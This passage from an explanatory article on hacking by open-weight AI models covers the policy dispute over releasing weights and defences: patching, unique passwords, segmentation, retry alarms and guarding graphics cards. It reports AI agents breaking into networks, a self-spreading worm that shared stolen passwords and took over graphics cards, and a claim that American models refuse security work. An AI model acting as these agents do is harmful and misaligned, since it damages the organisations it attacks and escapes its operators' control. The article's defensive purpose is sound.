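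The travel agency could not run GLM-5.2 and would need a model that fits on a gaming graphics card. The Hugging Face case doesn't show whether such a model could analyse a log like this one.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Later in July, the chipmaker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models for security. Its case rests largely on the Hugging Face investigation. Nvidia argues that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced models on their own machines are held back when speed matters most, and that open models give more organisations access to good defensive tools and keep their data private. Members of the alliance and other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

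Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and saying that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. He disputed the letter's claim that open access makes safeguards easier and helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely where attackers have a strong advantage, and wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether a particular model raises the risk.

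Companies on both sides of the dispute have a commercial stake in it. Nvidia sells the chips organisations need to run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Sacks also argued that American models should not refuse security work that Chinese models do without difficulty.

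Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model probably depends on how quickly people install updates. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. However, a defender can scan its own source code before publishing it, and a single update can protect millions of users. An open model that finds flaws in a browser with automatic updates may help defenders overall, but the same model probably helps attackers more when the target is a streaming box that never receives an update.

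Testing before release can measure what a model is able to do, but someone has to act on the result. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights after UK AISI and CAISI tested the model and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks.

Uren thinks efforts to keep dangerous models away from criminals cannot succeed, and wants governments to concentrate on making systems more secure. Uren is right at least about Z.ai's and Moonshot's models, which are already public. Holding back the next model can still help, because each month before its release gives defenders more time to fix the vulnerabilities it would find.

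### Updates, settings and passwords

All 300 servers in the test by Luo and colleagues had a published flaw, so installing the fixes would have closed that way in to every model tested. Owners also have to install fixes quickly, because attackers can use a fix to locate the flaw, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. The travel agency would first need to update the file-sharing program, or take it off the internet if nobody outside the office uses it.

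In the 12 scenarios in the TU Wien studies, the weakness was a bad setting or a password in a readable file, which updates would not have fixed. Owners have to look for these weaknesses themselves, and a local agent could help. The small model that Normann and colleagues trained to take over such machines could also check a company's own servers, cheaply and without sending anything to a provider. A clean result wouldn't prove that a server is safe.

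Agents exploit any login they find. The Wired journalist's agent failed to guess a password but got into the Linux PC with a key stored on another computer, and copies of the Toronto worm shared the passwords they collected. If every account has its own password, a stolen password opens only one account. Passwords also need safe storage, as the worm's accidental outbreak showed. After a break-in, the company has to replace every login the intruder might have seen, as Hugging Face did with the affected ones.

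### Barriers inside the network

Guan and colleagues recommend dividing a network into segments. This also adds steps to an attack, because the intruder has to find a route between segments. Open-weight models have been weakest at long attacks. GLM-5.2 gained access to internal networks in some of Irregular's tests but did not complete any multi-stage scenario.

Separating the network gives less protection as models become more reliable. Suppose that separation adds five steps to an attack, and that each model gets past every step at a constant rate, inferred from its average progress in AISI's 32-step network. The extra steps would reduce the chance of completing an attack by about 33% for GLM-5.2, 19% for Kimi K3 and less than 4% for the leading US models.

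A barrier with no usable route through it doesn't lose its value in this way. If the travel agency's website has no connection to its payroll computer, even a highly reliable agent that controls the website can't reach payroll over the network. Companies should therefore remove unnecessary connections first, then make the remaining ones harder to use.

### Noticing repeated attempts

Local agents depend heavily on retries, and retries leave traces. The Toronto worm made about 44 failed attempts per run. If each had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm would be:

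1 − 0.95^44 ≈ 90%

Even at 2% per attempt, the chance would be 59%. But an alarm only helps if someone acts on it before the attack is over. The Hugging Face intruder moved through internal systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes, any day of the week.

Limiting retries also reduces what an agent can achieve, since about a third of the worm's takeovers came from retries. Temporarily blocking an account or address after several failures would slow an agent considerably, although a strict limit could lock out the account's owner.

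According to Help Net Security, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance listed signs that an AI agent was behind the Hugging Face attack, including repeating actions that had already succeeded, following a brilliant move with pointless commands, and taking inefficient paths no person would choose. Probst and colleagues saw similar repetition in the small models they tested. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, so alarms should respond mainly to the actions themselves, such as one machine trying to log in to many others, whether a person or an agent is responsible.

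### Idle graphics cards

A worm that carries its own model needs graphics cards to run it. In the Toronto experiment, agents with administrator access usually managed to install the model on these cards. Every card they take over gives the attacker free computing power, and the attack no longer depends on a provider or on the attacker's own hardware.

Companies can limit which accounts and programs may use their graphics cards, and set alerts for when a card that should be idle runs for hours. They can also watch for very large files arriving on servers that have no reason to store them. On servers that never use language models, they could block downloads from Hugging Face, where some of Palisade's agents got the weights, without affecting normal work.

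A company can let its servers connect only to the outside addresses they need. This cuts off copies of the worm that rely on an outside model because their machines lack a suitable graphics card. It limits how a worm spreads, but it doesn't stop an attacker who runs the model on a gaming card at home and sends only ordinary commands to the target.

### The preparation window

The capability lag gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time. When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, defenders who can use it have until an open-weight model catches up to find and fix the flaws that it exposes. For one flaw, the margin is:

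time to spare = capability lag − (time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it)

Suppose a software company takes two months to find a flaw in its product using a new closed model and one month to write the fix, and the travel agency takes another three months to install it. The agency is then protected after six months. If large open-weight models catch up with the closed model after four months, attackers with data-centre hardware could have two months to find the flaw and use it against the agency. If models that run on gaming cards take 13 months to catch up, the agency will have installed the fix seven months before attackers at home have such a model. If the agency instead installs the fix within two weeks, it is protected after three and a half months, before either group catches up.

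The calculation assumes that defenders can use the closed model as soon as it exists. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview reached only selected partners, so a small business benefited only if those partners checked the software it used. Finding 10,000 flaws also protects nobody until developers fix them and users install the fixes.

The window has already closed for flaws that are public, such as the one in the travel agency's file-sharing program. It also doesn't help devices that no longer receive updates, however long the lag is.
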